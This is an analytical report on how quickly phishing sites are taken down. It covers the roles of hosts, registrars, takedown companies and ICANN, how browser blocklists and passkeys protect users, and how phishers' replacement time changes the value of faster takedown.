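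APWG's uptime figures vary too erratically to reflect defenders' performance alone. Mean uptime fell to a record low of 23 hours and 10 minutes in the first half of 2012, and CircleID's *2012 Global Phishing Trends* (2012) called uptime a good indicator of success in blocking attacks. A year later the mean had almost doubled, to 44 hours and 39 minutes, according to PhishingBox's *Summary of Global Phishing Survey 1H 2013*. By late 2014 the median had risen again to just over ten hours, and Sophos' *Phishing study finds major brands heavily targeted, niche sites also at risk* raised the possibility that the monitoring had become less accurate. A change in who is phishing may also affect the average. APWG's *Global Phishing Survey 1H2010* reports that uptimes rose after Avalanche, a gang that had dominated phishing, largely gave it up.

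The mix of sites has also changed. In 2007 phishers usually put their pages on hacked machines. Today they buy most of the domains they use, and free hosting is easy to get. If hacked sites last longest and free pages shortest, as in Kaspersky's data, a shift from hacked sites to free pages would lower the median lifetime even if no company responded faster.

Defenders have probably become quicker at removing the typical site. Registrars now suspend some domains within about an hour of a listing, and many new domains disappear long before their registration expires. But the 72% fall does not measure that progress, because the mean fell by only 12% between the same two studies. If Lee and colleagues' mean is even roughly right, most of the gain came from sites that would have been short-lived anyway.

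## Why some hosts and registrars act faster than others

Hosts and registrars usually remove a phishing site because someone asks them to, and rarely because a law compels them. The company that receives the request decides how to respond. The wide variation in how long sites stay up therefore depends as much on the people who send takedown requests, or fail to, as on the companies that receive them.

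### How a takedown request works

For *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime*, Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson interviewed 24 people at takedown companies, impersonated organisations, hosts, registrars and British police forces. Takedown requests usually come from the impersonated company or a takedown company that it pays. Police send far fewer. Interviewees from takedown companies reported an average of 21,596 takedowns for each year they had done the work, while police officers reported 119. Hutchings and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers closely, since some organisations count addresses and others count sites, but this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 180 to 1.

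Some impersonated companies don't try to take down a phishing site that seems unlikely to do much damage. They expect it to reappear if it is removed and prefer to spend the money on catching attempts to use stolen passwords.

The sender of a takedown request must first work out whether to contact the host, the site's owner or the registrar, and then supply evidence. The registrar NiceNIC asks for the exact address, screenshots, timestamps and an explanation of how the domain is involved (*ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, 2026). Hutchings and colleagues heard of one recipient that wants a ticket in its own system, another that prefers an encrypted list of addresses, and a third that expects a phone call in Mandarin. Takedown companies tailor their requests to these preferences and get faster service, while police usually send a standard form.

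A host or registrar may look at a reported site and see nothing wrong. Some phishers hide the page from visitors in the host's country. The rock-phish gang used meaningless domain names and kept its fake bank pages on a hidden server, so neither the registrar nor the owner of a hacked machine saw an obvious imitation of a bank. In 2007, Moore and Clayton found almost no correlation between the number of rock-phish domains that registrars removed on a given day and the number of machines that internet providers cleaned up. They concluded that the two groups were hardly cooperating.

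A registrar that acts on a takedown request ends a customer's contract because of a stranger's claim. Its terms of service normally forbid crime, which gives it some protection, but it may still lose a paying customer or cut off an innocent one. It often faces no penalty for ignoring the request. According to *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008), no law anywhere set out what a phishing notice must contain or what would happen to a company that ignored one. In 2003, when phishing was new, people requesting takedowns often had more success if they complained that the site used a bank's logo, or even its font, without permission. Hosts already took copyright complaints seriously because American and European law could make them liable if they didn't.

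Some hosts and registrars want a court order before they act. In 2013 the registrar easyDNS refused a request from a London police unit because no court had found the website illegal, though its policy makes an exception for phishing. One police interviewee told Hutchings and colleagues that registrars ask for a court order in about 80% of cases. If the company is abroad, the formal route through foreign police can take three months, far longer than almost any phishing site lasts.

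Takedown companies try to prevent such delays through practice and personal contacts. Netcraft's *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* describes software that automatically pursues stalled requests and direct connections to hosts' systems, and reports a median takedown time of 33 minutes. Netcraft is advertising its own service, but its method matches what the interviewees said works.

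### Five free hosts, and how suppliers learn

Hosts do differ from one another. From February to June 2007, Moore and Clayton tracked phishing pages on five services that gave away web space:

| Host | Phishing sites | Mean lifetime (hours) | Median lifetime (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 174 | 23.79 | 6.88 |
| doramail | 155 | 32.78 | 18.06 |
| pochta.ru | 1,253 | 33.79 | 16.83 |
| alice.it | 159 | 52.43 | 18.83 |
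| by.ru | 254 | 53.11 | 38.16 |

Yahoo was probably even faster than this. About half of the phishing sites on its service were already gone before they appeared on PhishTank, and the study left those out.

However, Yahoo's staff may not be the only reason for its faster takedowns. The phishing pages on its service imitated many different companies, while nearly all of those on the other four imitated eBay. If eBay was slow to send takedown requests, all four would look slow. That wouldn't as easily explain why by.ru's median was more than twice pochta.ru's, since both mostly hosted fake eBay pages.

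All five free hosts had a lower mean removal time than the 61.69 hours for ordinary phishing sites. Moore and Clayton suggest that a free host can delete a page at the first sign of trouble, while a paid host has to worry about disrupting a customer's business. But one of the five, by.ru, had a median removal time almost double that of ordinary sites.

Experience also affected how quickly hosts acted. Phishers began using alice.it in April 2007, and the host removed nothing until early May, so sites lasted anywhere from weeks to days depending on how early in April they were reported. After that, alice.it removed new sites much more promptly. The slow first month probably explains why its mean site lifetime was so much higher than doramail's although their medians were almost the same.

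Domains ending in .hk (Hong Kong) and .cn (China) followed the same pattern, lasting much longer when the rock-phish gang first began buying them than in later months. Moore and Clayton call this the "clued-up" effect. They saw no sign of it at the other four free hosts, most likely because phishers were using those hosts before the study began.

The evidence is three plots of lifetimes against dates, with no formal test, but it suggests that slow hosts and registrars are often slow only temporarily. If so, phishers have a reason to keep looking for ones that have never dealt with phishing.

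### Why the sender's motivation matters more than the law

Moore and Clayton compared phishing with other kinds of illegal content in 2007 and early 2008 to find out what makes removal fast. The phishing sites on free hosting and hacked machines all imitated the two brands of one large e-commerce company, and the table includes only the ones the company knew about.

| Content | Who sought removal | Mean lifetime (hours) | Median lifetime (hours) |
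|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on hacked machines | The impersonated company | 3.5 | 0 |
| Phishing on free hosting | The impersonated company | 4.3 | 0 |
| Phishing on fast-flux networks | Banks and other targets | 96.1 | 25.5 |
| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 222.2 | 24.5 |
| Recruitment of money mules | Mostly volunteers | 308.2 | 188 |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and national police | 719 | 288 |
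| Illegal pharmacies on fast-flux networks | Apparently nobody | 1,370.7 | 1,404.5 |

(A median of zero means that most of the sites had gone before the researchers' first check. A fake escrow agent pretends to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive.)

Legal penalties do not decide how fast material is removed. Child sexual abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, yet they stayed online over 150 times as long as the phishing sites that the company knew about. Moore and Clayton attribute this to how the work is divided. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, gets images hosted in Britain removed within about two days. For images hosted elsewhere, it only notifies the police or a partner hotline in that country, because it believes it has no authority to contact foreign hosts. The report may then pass through several police offices, each short of money and more interested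 in catching the offender than in removing the page. Banks and their contractors write directly to the host, whatever country it is in.

The two fast-flux rows are a closer comparison because the hosting technique is the same. The pharmacies lasted 14 times as long as the phishing sites. Registrars may account for some of that gap, since it is harder to judge whether an online pharmacy is illegal than whether a bank's site is fake. But a difference that large is hard to explain unless hardly anyone was asking for the pharmacies to be taken down.

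In October 2007, criminals set up seven mule-recruitment domains in the name of a real firm, the Draper Investment Company. All seven disappeared together after an average of 40 hours, apparently because the firm complained. Eight days later the same design reappeared under the name of an invented firm, Cronos Investment, and those sites lasted 214 hours on average. Most real firms in the study only posted a warning on their own websites, and the sites imitating them lasted about as long as the Cronos sites or longer.

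Banks lose money to mule recruiters because phishers need mules to move what they steal. But removing one recruitment site helps every bank a little, including competitors, so none of them did it. A public body doesn't have this problem. For example, Netcraft's work for Britain's NCSC protects people whichever bank they use. However, the takedown speeds Netcraft reports don't show how long the same sites would have stayed up without its work.

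The law still has some effect. Moore and Clayton describe two experiments in which researchers sent hosts false copyright complaints. In 2003 an Oxford group posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, published in the nineteenth century, on a British and an American host, then claimed it was still under copyright. The British host removed it. The American host asked for the declaration under penalty of perjury that American law requires. The researchers would not give it, and the text stayed up. In 2004 a Dutch project repeated the test with an 1871 text at ten internet providers. Seven removed it within three hours to three days, some only after a second message.

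Moore and Clayton take this as more evidence that persistence matters most. It also shows that legal rules can determine how much proof a host demands. The experiments covered only twelve hosts and no customer objected, so they can't show how often hosts make such mistakes in practice.

### Takedown companies that kept their lists to themselves

A motivated company can't ask for the removal of a site it doesn't know about. The e-commerce company in the 2008 study missed 155 of the 395 phishing sites on free hosting and 88 of the 193 on hacked machines. The missed sites lasted an average of 114.7 hours on free hosting and 103.8 hours on hacked machines, compared with about four hours for the sites the company knew about.

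This may overstate the value of a request. Sites the company missed may have sent less spam, in which case fewer members of the public would have reported them directly to the host. But a long-lived site has more time to turn up on the company's list, which should have made removal of the known sites look slower.

In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, the same researchers examine why takedown companies missed so many phishing sites. They had six months of phishing addresses from several sources, including two takedown companies that shared their lists with the researchers but not with each other. Company A might find a fake page for a bank that had hired company B. If B never learned of it, nobody acted on the bank's behalf, and the site lasted about five days longer. If B found out late, the delay averaged two days. The researchers weren't sure why the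 sites that B never found went offline at all, but guessed that other people had reported them to the hosts.

Clayton and Moore (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle “phishing”*, estimated that sharing would have cut the total time that phishing sites spent online over the six months by 56% across both companies' clients. The total would have fallen from 1,005,000 hours to 418,000 for company A's clients and from 78,000 to 61,000 for company B's. Company A did worse partly because its clients were larger, and the share of missed sites rose with the size of the bank.

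They also estimated that not sharing puts $326 million a year at risk. This estimate is much less reliable than their figures in hours because it comes from their 2007 model, which assumes that a site gains as many victims on its sixth day as on its second. Later studies found that most victims are caught early.

Eric Olson, an executive at the takedown company Cyveillance, objected in a comment on the post to companies being made to share their findings. He wrote that finding phishing sites takes expensive staff and technology, and that a company forced to help weaker competitors would move its best people to other products. He also rejected the post's comparison with antivirus companies, which had shared samples of malicious software since the early 1990s. Clayton and Moore suggested that takedown companies could form a club, so that new competitors couldn't benefit without contributing.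 They thought the banks could insist on sharing because the banks were paying for the work and would gain most. Harvard Magazine later reported that Moore had tried and failed to persuade the takedown companies.

### What ICANN's abuse duty has changed

Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and registries to act promptly against phishing, malware and a few other technical abuses, which gives them a stronger reason to respond. ICANN GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the committee that represents governments at ICANN, records that 94% of registrars' votes and 80% of registries' votes were in favour of the change.

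ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations under the new rules in the first two years and resolved more than 480, according to NiceNIC. About 66% led the registrar or registry to stop the abuse, and another 8% led to steps that disrupted it, often on hacked sites. In total the investigations dealt with more than 25,000 domains. The Cybercrime Information Center counted 2.30 million maliciously registered phishing domains in the second of those years alone, so the investigations directly reached about 1% of that number. (The comparison is rough. ICANN's figure includes other kinds of abuse, and its contracts don't cover country domains such as .cn.)

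Formal punishment is rare. ICANN (2026) reported four breach notices under the new rules up to December 2025. It sent termination notices to eleven registrars in April 2026, but mainly over unpaid fees (*Contractual Compliance Report*, 2026). The small number of breach notices doesn't prove that the duty is weak, since a registrar that fixes the problem during an investigation never receives one. Others may act faster to avoid being investigated. ICANN's board has said that ICANN's case data can't measure the overall effect because they cover only the cases that reach it. In April 2026, ICANN presented a plan to look for registrars that break the rules even when no one has complained (*Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework*, 2026).

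Independent measurements are also inconclusive. DNSRF, a research organisation that follows what happens to reported domains, found in one analysis that registrars and registries acted on fewer than 80% of reports within 24 hours on average, and that registries took 64% of those actions. In another, fewer than 10% of reports appeared to lead to any action, and registrars took over 75% of those actions. The analyses disagree about which group acts more often, probably more because of their samples and methods than because of the industry itself.

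Bunton (2026) runs the NetBeacon Institute, which the operator of .org set up to measure phishing and malware. *Measuring & Attributing Disruption*, his paper, explains that the institute, like the uptime studies, can't always tell a takedown from cloaking or from a phisher's own deletion. One of the institute's two methods checks the domain and the page for 30 days, and the other checks only the domain, for seven days. Including page removals and late action raises the measured mitigation rate by roughly 30%. In June 2026 NetBeacon still listed median mitigation times among the figures it planned to publish.

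The registrar NiceNIC (2026) reports that it suspended 8,160 of the 10,314 domains it received complaints about in April 2026, with an average response time of 2.0 days, up from 1.7 in March. In Oest and colleagues' data, the last victim of an average attack arrived about 12 hours after detection. A registrar that takes two days would have saved almost nobody in such an attack, though it could still stop a long campaign that keeps using the same domain.

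Registrars also profit from selling domains in bulk. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* found that five registrars sold half of the blocklisted domains created in 2025 under generic endings such as .com. The harm from these sales falls on victims rather than the seller. But some registrars grew without attracting much abuse, so abuse isn't an inevitable result of high sales.

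### Hacked sites and wrongful takedowns

A clumsy takedown of a hacked site harms its innocent owner. One takedown company told Hutchings and colleagues that about 20% of hosts take the whole site offline instead of just the phishing page. The owner, who has already been hacked, then loses the website and has to spend time getting it back. For a hospital or a utility, the interruption could be dangerous.

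Leaving the owner of a hacked site to remove the phishing page is kinder but can be slow, because companies that know little about security are more likely to be hacked and less able to repair the damage. As a middle course, a host can disable the page at once and tell the owner how to close the security hole, which also makes a second attack less likely.

Hacked domains can be hard to tell apart from domains bought for phishing. In "domain shadowing", a phisher steals the owner's registrar login and adds subdomains to a legitimate domain. The subdomains look to an outsider as if the owner created them, and the registrar may suspend the whole domain by mistake.

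Other mistakes start with the sender. Companies have asked for the removal of their own marketing and recruitment sites because the department sending the request didn't know about them. Some requests name someone else's domain because of a typo or a missing hyphen. A few are malicious, such as attempts to knock a competitor offline, and a false request has almost no downside for the sender. Two interviewees called wrongful takedowns extremely rare, but seven others mentioned legitimate sites going down by accident. The study could not measure how often this happens, partly because the sender may never find out.

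NiceNIC's figures give some indication of how often it suspends domains by mistake. It restored 350 domains in April 2026, equal to 4.3% of the number it suspended that month, but it doesn't give the reasons. Some were probably hacked sites that the owners had cleaned up, so the share of mistaken suspensions could be much lower. It could also be higher, because owners who don't notice the suspension or don't know how to appeal aren't counted.

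Checks that catch these errors take time, so a host that skips them will look better in any table of takedown speeds. The answer may be to check little before acting against a new domain that only imitates a bank and more before acting against an established business, along the lines of ICANN's two examples.

A registrar's mistake may soon do more harm. CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals* describes a plan to make registrars investigate a customer's other domains once they have solid evidence against one. This could stop a phisher who has bought hundreds of names, but a registrar that misjudges one hacked site could also suspend all of its owner's other domains. NetBeacon has separately proposed giving every registrant a way to challenge a wrongful suspension, but this was not one of the two ideas ICANN's community chose to develop first. As of May 2026, the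 group drafting the new checks thought that existing procedures offered some protection, but it had not yet assessed the likely effect on registrants.

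## Browser warnings and account protection before a site is removed

A browser warning can protect people while a host or registrar is still considering a takedown request. Browser makers can show one without anyone's consent. Chrome, Safari and Firefox all use Google's blocklist, Safe Browsing, so one decision to list a site reaches a large audience. Those three browsers accounted for 81% of the known-visitor traffic in the records that Oest and colleagues studied. Edge uses Microsoft's equivalent, SmartScreen.

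### How an address reaches the browser

Blocklist operators find suspicious addresses through reports from companies and the public, and by monitoring spam and web traffic. They then check that each page is phishing, since a false warning would drive customers away from a legitimate business. Cloaking can delay this check. Finally, they have to get the result to users.

Chrome's default mode used to rely on a list of unsafe sites that was stored on the user's device and updated every 30 to 60 minutes. Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* (2024) reports that most unsafe sites now exist for less than ten minutes, so many are gone before the next update. The median lifespan in *7 Days Later* is much longer, at 5.5 hours. Google doesn't explain how it measured its figure, which also covers sites that spread malware, and the feed used in *7 Days Later* may miss very short-lived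 sites.

Since 2024, Chrome has checked most web addresses against a list of unsafe sites on Google's servers. It converts the address into a 32-byte code called a hash and encrypts the first four bytes. It sends these through a server run by another company, Fastly, which removes the user's IP address. Google returns every hash on its list that starts with those four bytes, and Chrome shows a warning if one of them matches the full hash. This way, Google doesn't learn who visited which page. Chrome skips the live check for sites on a stored list of safe addresses and uses the older downloaded list instead, so it may be slower to flag a phishing page on a trusted site.

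Live checking removes an average wait of 15 to 30 minutes, which is half the old update interval. In Oest and colleagues' data, about 3% of an attack's victims arrived in each hour after detection, so live checking would spare roughly 1% of the victims of an average attack. It would help far more against an attack that lasts less than an hour.

### How much warnings reduce an attack's success

Victim numbers fall after detection for several reasons, including spam filtering and takedown. To isolate the effect of warnings, Oest and colleagues calculated what share of victims used a browser with built-in warnings, and compared it with the share just before detection:

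relative success = share after detection ÷ share before detection

The ratio fell to 71.51% within an hour of detection and 43.55% within two, whereas it would have stayed at 100% if everyone had stopped visiting. It then declined more slowly until the seventh hour and stayed between 0 and 10% afterwards.

Oest and colleagues take this to mean that attacks were less than half as effective after two hours. If they calculated the ratio exactly as they describe, the true effect was larger. Browsers with warnings made up about 90% of the traffic, so stopping their visits shrinks the total as well as the group being measured. Suppose 90 of every 100 victims use these browsers and warnings stop 80% of those 90. That leaves 18 victims with protected browsers and 10 without, so the protected share is 18 ÷ 28, or 64%. Dividing by the original 90% gives 71%, almost exactly the ratio measured after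 one hour.

By the same reasoning, warnings would have stopped about 93% of victims with protected browsers after two hours and about 99% after seven hours. The 99% figure is hard to reconcile with the campaigns that kept catching people for months. The reduction in the first hour could therefore be between 28% and 80%, depending on how the researchers applied their definition.

Even by the lower estimates, a slow takedown adds little protection once an address is on a blocklist. After seven hours, removal would mainly protect people whose browsers show no warnings, such as users of Samsung's browser, which accounted for 8% of the traffic and had no phishing detection that the researchers knew of.

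### Why another study found so few sites listed

Lee and colleagues found Google's blocklist to be much weaker. It listed only 18.4% of the phishing addresses in their study and took an average of 108.73 hours (4.5 days) to list them. Seven other blocklists did worse, and the best of these, OpenPhish, listed under 6%.

The average delay is misleading because a few very late listings raised it. The median was only 5.80 hours, but that figure doesn't quite fit with the medians for direct links (4.89 hours) and links that redirected (5.73 hours). The median for the two groups combined can't be higher than both.

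Lee and colleagues also report that 83.93% of sites were gone before Google detected them. Elsewhere they describe the same figure as the share of takedowns that came sooner than Google's average delay of 108.73 hours. By that measure, if Google listed a site after one hour and a host removed it after ten, the site would still count as gone before Google detected it. The sites that Google listed had a median lifetime of 7.86 hours, which suggests that many were still up when the warnings began.

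The coverage is low partly because Lee and colleagues counted addresses, while Oest and colleagues counted victims. In the earlier study, by Oest and colleagues, the largest tenth of attacks drew 89% of the traffic, so a blocklist that caught only those would miss 90% of attacks and still cover most of the people at risk. Google may have caught the more important sites, since the ones it listed lasted longer than the rest, but it also had more time to find them.

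Lee and colleagues also compared their addresses with the list that browsers can download from Google. Google's server-side list can be larger because it doesn't have to fit on a phone, and its new entries take effect at once. Chrome's optional Enhanced Protection mode can also warn about pages that Google hasn't yet confirmed as phishing. With live checks, Chrome would therefore probably have blocked more than 18.4% of the sites.

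### What a controlled test found

The two studies also differed in who reported the sites. Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters in *PhishTime*. With PayPal's permission, they built 2,862 harmless copies of its login page and put most of them on newly bought domains with meaningless names. In six rounds from May 2019 to January 2020, they reported the pages and checked every ten minutes for a week whether browsers blocked them. Except where noted in the table, they reported each page to Google, APWG, PayPal and several other organisations at the same time.

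| Test pages | Listed by Google, desktop | Median delay | Listed in Chrome and Safari on phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt to hide | 92.9% | 57 minutes | 57.8% |
| Visible only to phones | 100% | 55 minutes | 0% |
| Reached through a redirecting link | 84–89% | Just under 3 hours | 9–26% |
| Hidden by newer methods | 0% | Never listed | 0% |
| Reported only to APWG | 98.1% | 2 hours 47 minutes | 51.9% |
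| Reported only to PayPal | 16.2% | 1 hour 6 minutes | 13.0% |

(The 57.8% appears to leave out the third round, when coverage fell in almost every browser. Including it gives about 50%.)

When phishing pages were reported promptly and didn't hide from detection, Google's blocklist worked quickly on desktops. Phones were a serious gap, especially as almost 63% of the victim traffic in the study of the financial company came from mobile devices. The second row shows the worst case, in which Google listed every page aimed only at phones, but the warnings appeared only on desktops, where the pages wouldn't have displayed anyway.

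The reporting channel mattered just as much. In 2019, Google listed nearly all the test pages that the researchers had reported only to APWG. Reporting to PayPal worked much less well, partly because PayPal's crawler had largely stopped visiting reported pages by the third round. PayPal fixed this after the researchers told it. APWG reports did reach Google in 2019, though Lee and colleagues suggest that Google missed most of their addresses because it isn't a member of APWG and can't see its list.

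More detailed reports also helped. Google listed 90.7% of a set of cloaked pages when the researchers used a Chrome tool that attached a screenshot and technical details, compared with 20.4% when they sent only the address. The detailed reports took longer, with a median of about ten hours.

The same team followed 4,393 real phishing addresses that imitated PayPal and reported any that browsers weren't yet blocking. All but 183 of them, about 4%, were blocked promptly. This is much better than the 18.4% coverage that Lee and colleagues found, and persistent reporting by people who knew the brand probably accounts for some of the difference. Site lifetimes may account for more. The test pages stayed up for a week, while half of Lee and colleagues' addresses were gone in under six hours, and a crawler can't confirm that a page is phishing after it has disappeared.

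### Warnings in 2025 and 2026

Google has since added more detection that doesn't depend on an existing list. Ackerman and Li (2025) say in *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection* that people using Enhanced Protection are twice as safe from phishing and other scams as those on the default setting. They are product managers at Google and give no underlying rates. People who turn on extra protection may also already be more careful. In Chrome 137, Google added a small language model that runs on the user's device and passes signals about suspicious pages to Safe Browsing.

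Independent tests still find large gaps in browser warnings. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to search newly issued security certificates for scam sites in October 2026, then opened each site in Chrome with Enhanced Protection on. Of the 934 sites that stole login details, Chrome warned about 44.1% when the system first found them. Some of those sites may not have had visitors yet, so a missing warning at that point doesn't always mean that someone's details were stolen.

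Kaur and colleagues reported every site to the blocklists and hosting providers and kept checking for a week, which allows a rare direct comparison of blocking with removal. Of the 374 sites that imitated banks and card companies, 80.5% went offline, while Chrome's coverage rose to 69.8%. The median delay was 29.5 hours for a Chrome warning and 39.9 hours for a site to go offline. These medians must exclude sites that were already blocked or offline at the first check, because such sites made up more than half of each group.

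Warnings were much rarer for scams that didn't steal login details, such as fake shops and job offers. Chrome initially flagged 7.9% of these.

The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives uses small samples of live phishing addresses. In its January 2026 test of 250 addresses, Edge blocked 70%, Chrome 72%, Opera 74% and Firefox 75% (*Microsoft Edge*, 2026). With a sample this small, those differences could easily be chance. Two security products, Avast and Norton, blocked 94%, so the browsers were missing sites that other products could detect. But paid or add-on protection isn't reliably better. In the laboratory's November 2025 test, Avast blocked 95% of the addresses and Dr. Web only 38% (*Anti-Phishing Comparative Test*, 2025).

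Google caught 92.9% of the plain test pages in 2019, but real phishers hide their pages, and most of those pages are not reported to Google within minutes of launch. These results therefore don't show that browsers have become worse since 2019.

### Securing accounts after the visit

Even a browser warning issued at the moment of detection comes too late for the roughly 63% of victims who have already visited the site. The impersonated company can still protect them, because fraud followed the visit by an average of 5.19 days in Oest and colleagues' data. Fraudulent transactions accumulated steadily over two weeks, and only about 4% came later.

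The company can use this delay because its records link some visits to phishing sites with customers' accounts. Once someone reports a site, the company can search those records for customers who visited it, including before the report. It can then watch their accounts for unusual payments, or cancel open sessions and require a new password.

If the delay between visit and fraud follows an exponential curve with a mean of 5.19 days, 82% of the fraud happens more than a day after the visit and 68% more than two days after. Securing every affected account within a day could therefore prevent about four fifths of these losses. This simple model is rough, since it predicts that 7% of the fraud would come after two weeks, compared with the 4% measured.

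In practice, the company would miss many victims, because its records cover only some phishing sites and it can't link most visits to an account. The 5.19-day average also covers only successful fraud, so it excludes accounts that the company locked in time.

Resetting every visitor's password would also inconvenience many people who would not have been defrauded. Only 7.42% of identified visitors, or about one in 13, later suffered fraud. Extra checks on large or unusual payments would be less disruptive.

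Phishers can respond by using stolen details sooner. Oest and colleagues note that the growing chance of intervention already encourages them to act quickly. A password reset also can't undo the theft of a card number or an identity document.

### Logins that don't work on a fake site

A passkey, a pair of cryptographic keys, prevents the theft of a login. The user's device keeps one key secret, and the website stores the other. To log the user in, the device signs a one-time challenge from the site. The browser allows this only on the domain for which the user created the passkey, so on a lookalike domain the device has no matching key, and the victim has no password to type.

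Passkeys also defeat phishing sites that relay the real login page, because the browser checks the domain the victim is visiting. Hardware security keys offer the same protection, and Oest and colleagues suggest that companies may need to require them against such attacks. A one-time code sent by text message doesn't help, since the victim can type it into the fake page and the phisher can use it immediately.

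The protection passkeys provide doesn't depend on how quickly anyone finds or removes a phishing site. If every customer of a bank could log in only with a passkey, a fake login page would collect no usable logins whether it stayed up for an hour or a month. The loss per attack would fall, including losses among people who visit the page before it is detected.

Most services that offer passkeys, however, still let users log in another way in case they lose a device. A phishing page can claim that the passkey isn't working and ask for a password and a text-message code instead. Phishers can also target the account-recovery process, or use malware to steal a session after the user has logged in. Passkeys also protect only logins. Phishers can use a fake toll bill to collect a card number without asking the victim to log in, and someone who has been persuaded to send money to a criminal will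 log in to the real bank to do it.

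## How quickly phishers replace what they lose

A phisher who loses a site still has the phishing kit, the list of targets and often a supply of hacked machines. How much harm a takedown prevents therefore depends on the replacement time, which is how long the phisher needs to get an attack running again. The rock-phish gang of 2007 is a useful case because it constantly lost both machines and domains and replaced them in different ways.

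### Machines and domains in the rock-phish gang

The gang pointed its domains at a shared pool of interchangeable hacked machines, which relayed visitors to hidden servers holding up to 20 fake bank sites. Over eight weeks, Moore and Clayton counted 421 domains and 125 machines, with 1 to 75 domains and 2 to 22 machines working at any one time. The whole system failed only once, at the start of the study, when the gang lost the machines that answered DNS queries for its domains.

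Moore and Clayton compared how many machines the gang lost each day with how many it added, and did the same for domains. The correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two quantities rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relationship, was 0.740 for machines and 0.340 for domains. Losses therefore accounted for 55% of the daily variation in new machines (the square of 0.740), but only 12% for new domains. In their slides, Moore and Clayton attribute this to the gang replacing machines automatically and domains manually, as domains cost more and are harder to buy automatically.

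The coefficients don't give a replacement time in hours, and because they compare counts from the same day, a domain bought three days after a loss would look unrelated to it. But there is other evidence that the gang didn't wait for takedowns before buying domains. In March 2007 it kept buying .hk names from a registrar that was slow to remove them, and its stock of working domains grew. Moore and Clayton suggest that old domains became less useful as spam filters began blocking them. If so, the gang would have needed new ones even without any suspensions.

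During the study the gang also introduced fast-flux, which rotated each domain through five machines at a time. These domains used 4,287 addresses in eight weeks. This made taking down the machines impractical, so defenders had to rely on registrars.

| Type of attack | Mean life of a site or domain (hours) | Median (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing sites | 62 | 20 |
| Rock-phish domains | 95 | 55 |
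| Fast-flux domains | 196 | 111 |

The fast-flux figures come from only 57 domains. *An Empirical Analysis of the Current State of Phishing Attack and Defence* (Moore and Clayton, 2007), a version of the study from five months earlier, covered the same weeks and reported a mean lifetime of 454 hours for 67 domains. In both versions, fast-flux domains lasted much longer than the gang's other domains, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

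Ordinary phishers had no such pool of machines, but they could also replace a site easily. *Spam and Phishing* (Clayton, 2009) describes how they used web searches to find vulnerable sites and uploaded the kit as a single ZIP file. Attackers hacked many of the same sites repeatedly. The security company F-Secure, summarizing a study by Moore and Clayton, reports that attackers broke into 20% of hacked sites again. If a host deletes the phishing page without fixing the security hole, phishers may therefore be able to use the same site again.

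Later gangs also bought domains routinely. Avalanche, which eWeek's *'Avalanche' Cyber Gang Dominated Phishing Attacks* describes as a possible successor to the rock-phish gang, registered names at one to three registrars at a time. iTnews' *Avalanche the most prolific phishing group of 2009* (2009) reports that it was looking for registrars that wouldn't notice. Rasmussen's *2nd Half Phishing Report* attributes 84,250 attacks in the second half of 2009 to Avalanche, but lists only 6,372 maliciously registered domains for all phishers in that period. Even if Avalanche had bought all of them, each would have supported 13 attacks on average, so the domain cost per attack was very low.

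### When faster takedown means more victims

A simple model shows why replacement time matters. It uses Moore and Clayton's victim counts, but the model itself is not theirs. Suppose a phisher runs one site at a time, always launches another after a takedown, and sends a fresh batch of lures for each new site. Then:

victims per day = V(L) ÷ (L + r)

Here L is the uptime in days, r is the replacement time in days, and V(L) is the number of victims a site catches in L days. A site catches 18 victims in one day and 30 in two and a half days, according to the 2007 estimates.

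| Replacement time | Victims per day, sites last 2.5 days | Victims per day, sites last 1 day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 18 | +50% |
| 12 hours | 10 | 12 | +20% |
| 30 hours | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 days | 4.6 | 3.6 | −22% |
| 7 days | 3.2 | 2.3 | −29% |

With instant replacement, faster takedown increases the number of victims by half. A site catches 18 people on its first day but only 8 on each later day, so a takedown after one day replaces a slow period with a busy one. The two uptimes do equal harm when:

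18 ÷ (1 + r) = 30 ÷ (2.5 + r)

This gives r = 1.25 days, or 30 hours. If replacement takes longer than that, faster takedown reduces harm, but by at most 40%, from 30 victims to 18.

The threshold depends heavily on the data. The earlier version of the 2007 study estimated 25 victims on the first day and 10 on each later day, which raises the threshold to 36 hours. Oest and colleagues' traffic records lower it to about 12 hours, if we compare removing a site at detection with leaving it up until its last victim arrives. The 2007 figures start at the first report of a site, so r is strictly the time from one site's removal to the first report of the next.

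Much faster takedown can reverse the increase in daily victims. Suppose phishers take 12 hours to replace a site, and the 18 first-day victims arrive evenly. Cutting uptime from two and a half days to one raises the number of victims per day from 10 to 12. Cutting it to 15 hours brings the number back to 10, and cutting it to one hour lowers it to about 1.4. These figures leave out everyone who visits before the first report.

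### What the phisher runs short of

This result depends on the model's assumption that phishers can always send more lures. Suppose instead that a phisher can send only one batch a week, however many sites are available. Each batch then catches 30 people if the site lasts two and a half days and 18 if it lasts one. The faster takedown cuts harm by 40% even if the phisher can replace the site immediately, because the links already sent lead to the old site.

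A phisher can avoid this loss by sending links that pass through an intermediate address. Most of the phishing emails in Oest and colleagues' study used such links. If the phisher controls that address and it stays up, they can point it at the new site, and the links in the old emails will work again. Taking down only the final page would then interrupt the attack for no longer than the phisher takes to replace it.

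The spam data from 2008 support the assumption that each site gets its own lures. Moore and colleagues found that more than half of the ordinary phishing sites in their spam collection appeared on only one occasion. The average ordinary site had about 2,300 recorded messages, and the average fast-flux domain about 20,200. These figures don't show whether phishers could have sent more spam if they had lost sites faster. The rock-phish gang probably had some limit on its capacity, since it could use a hacked machine either to relay visitors or to send spam.

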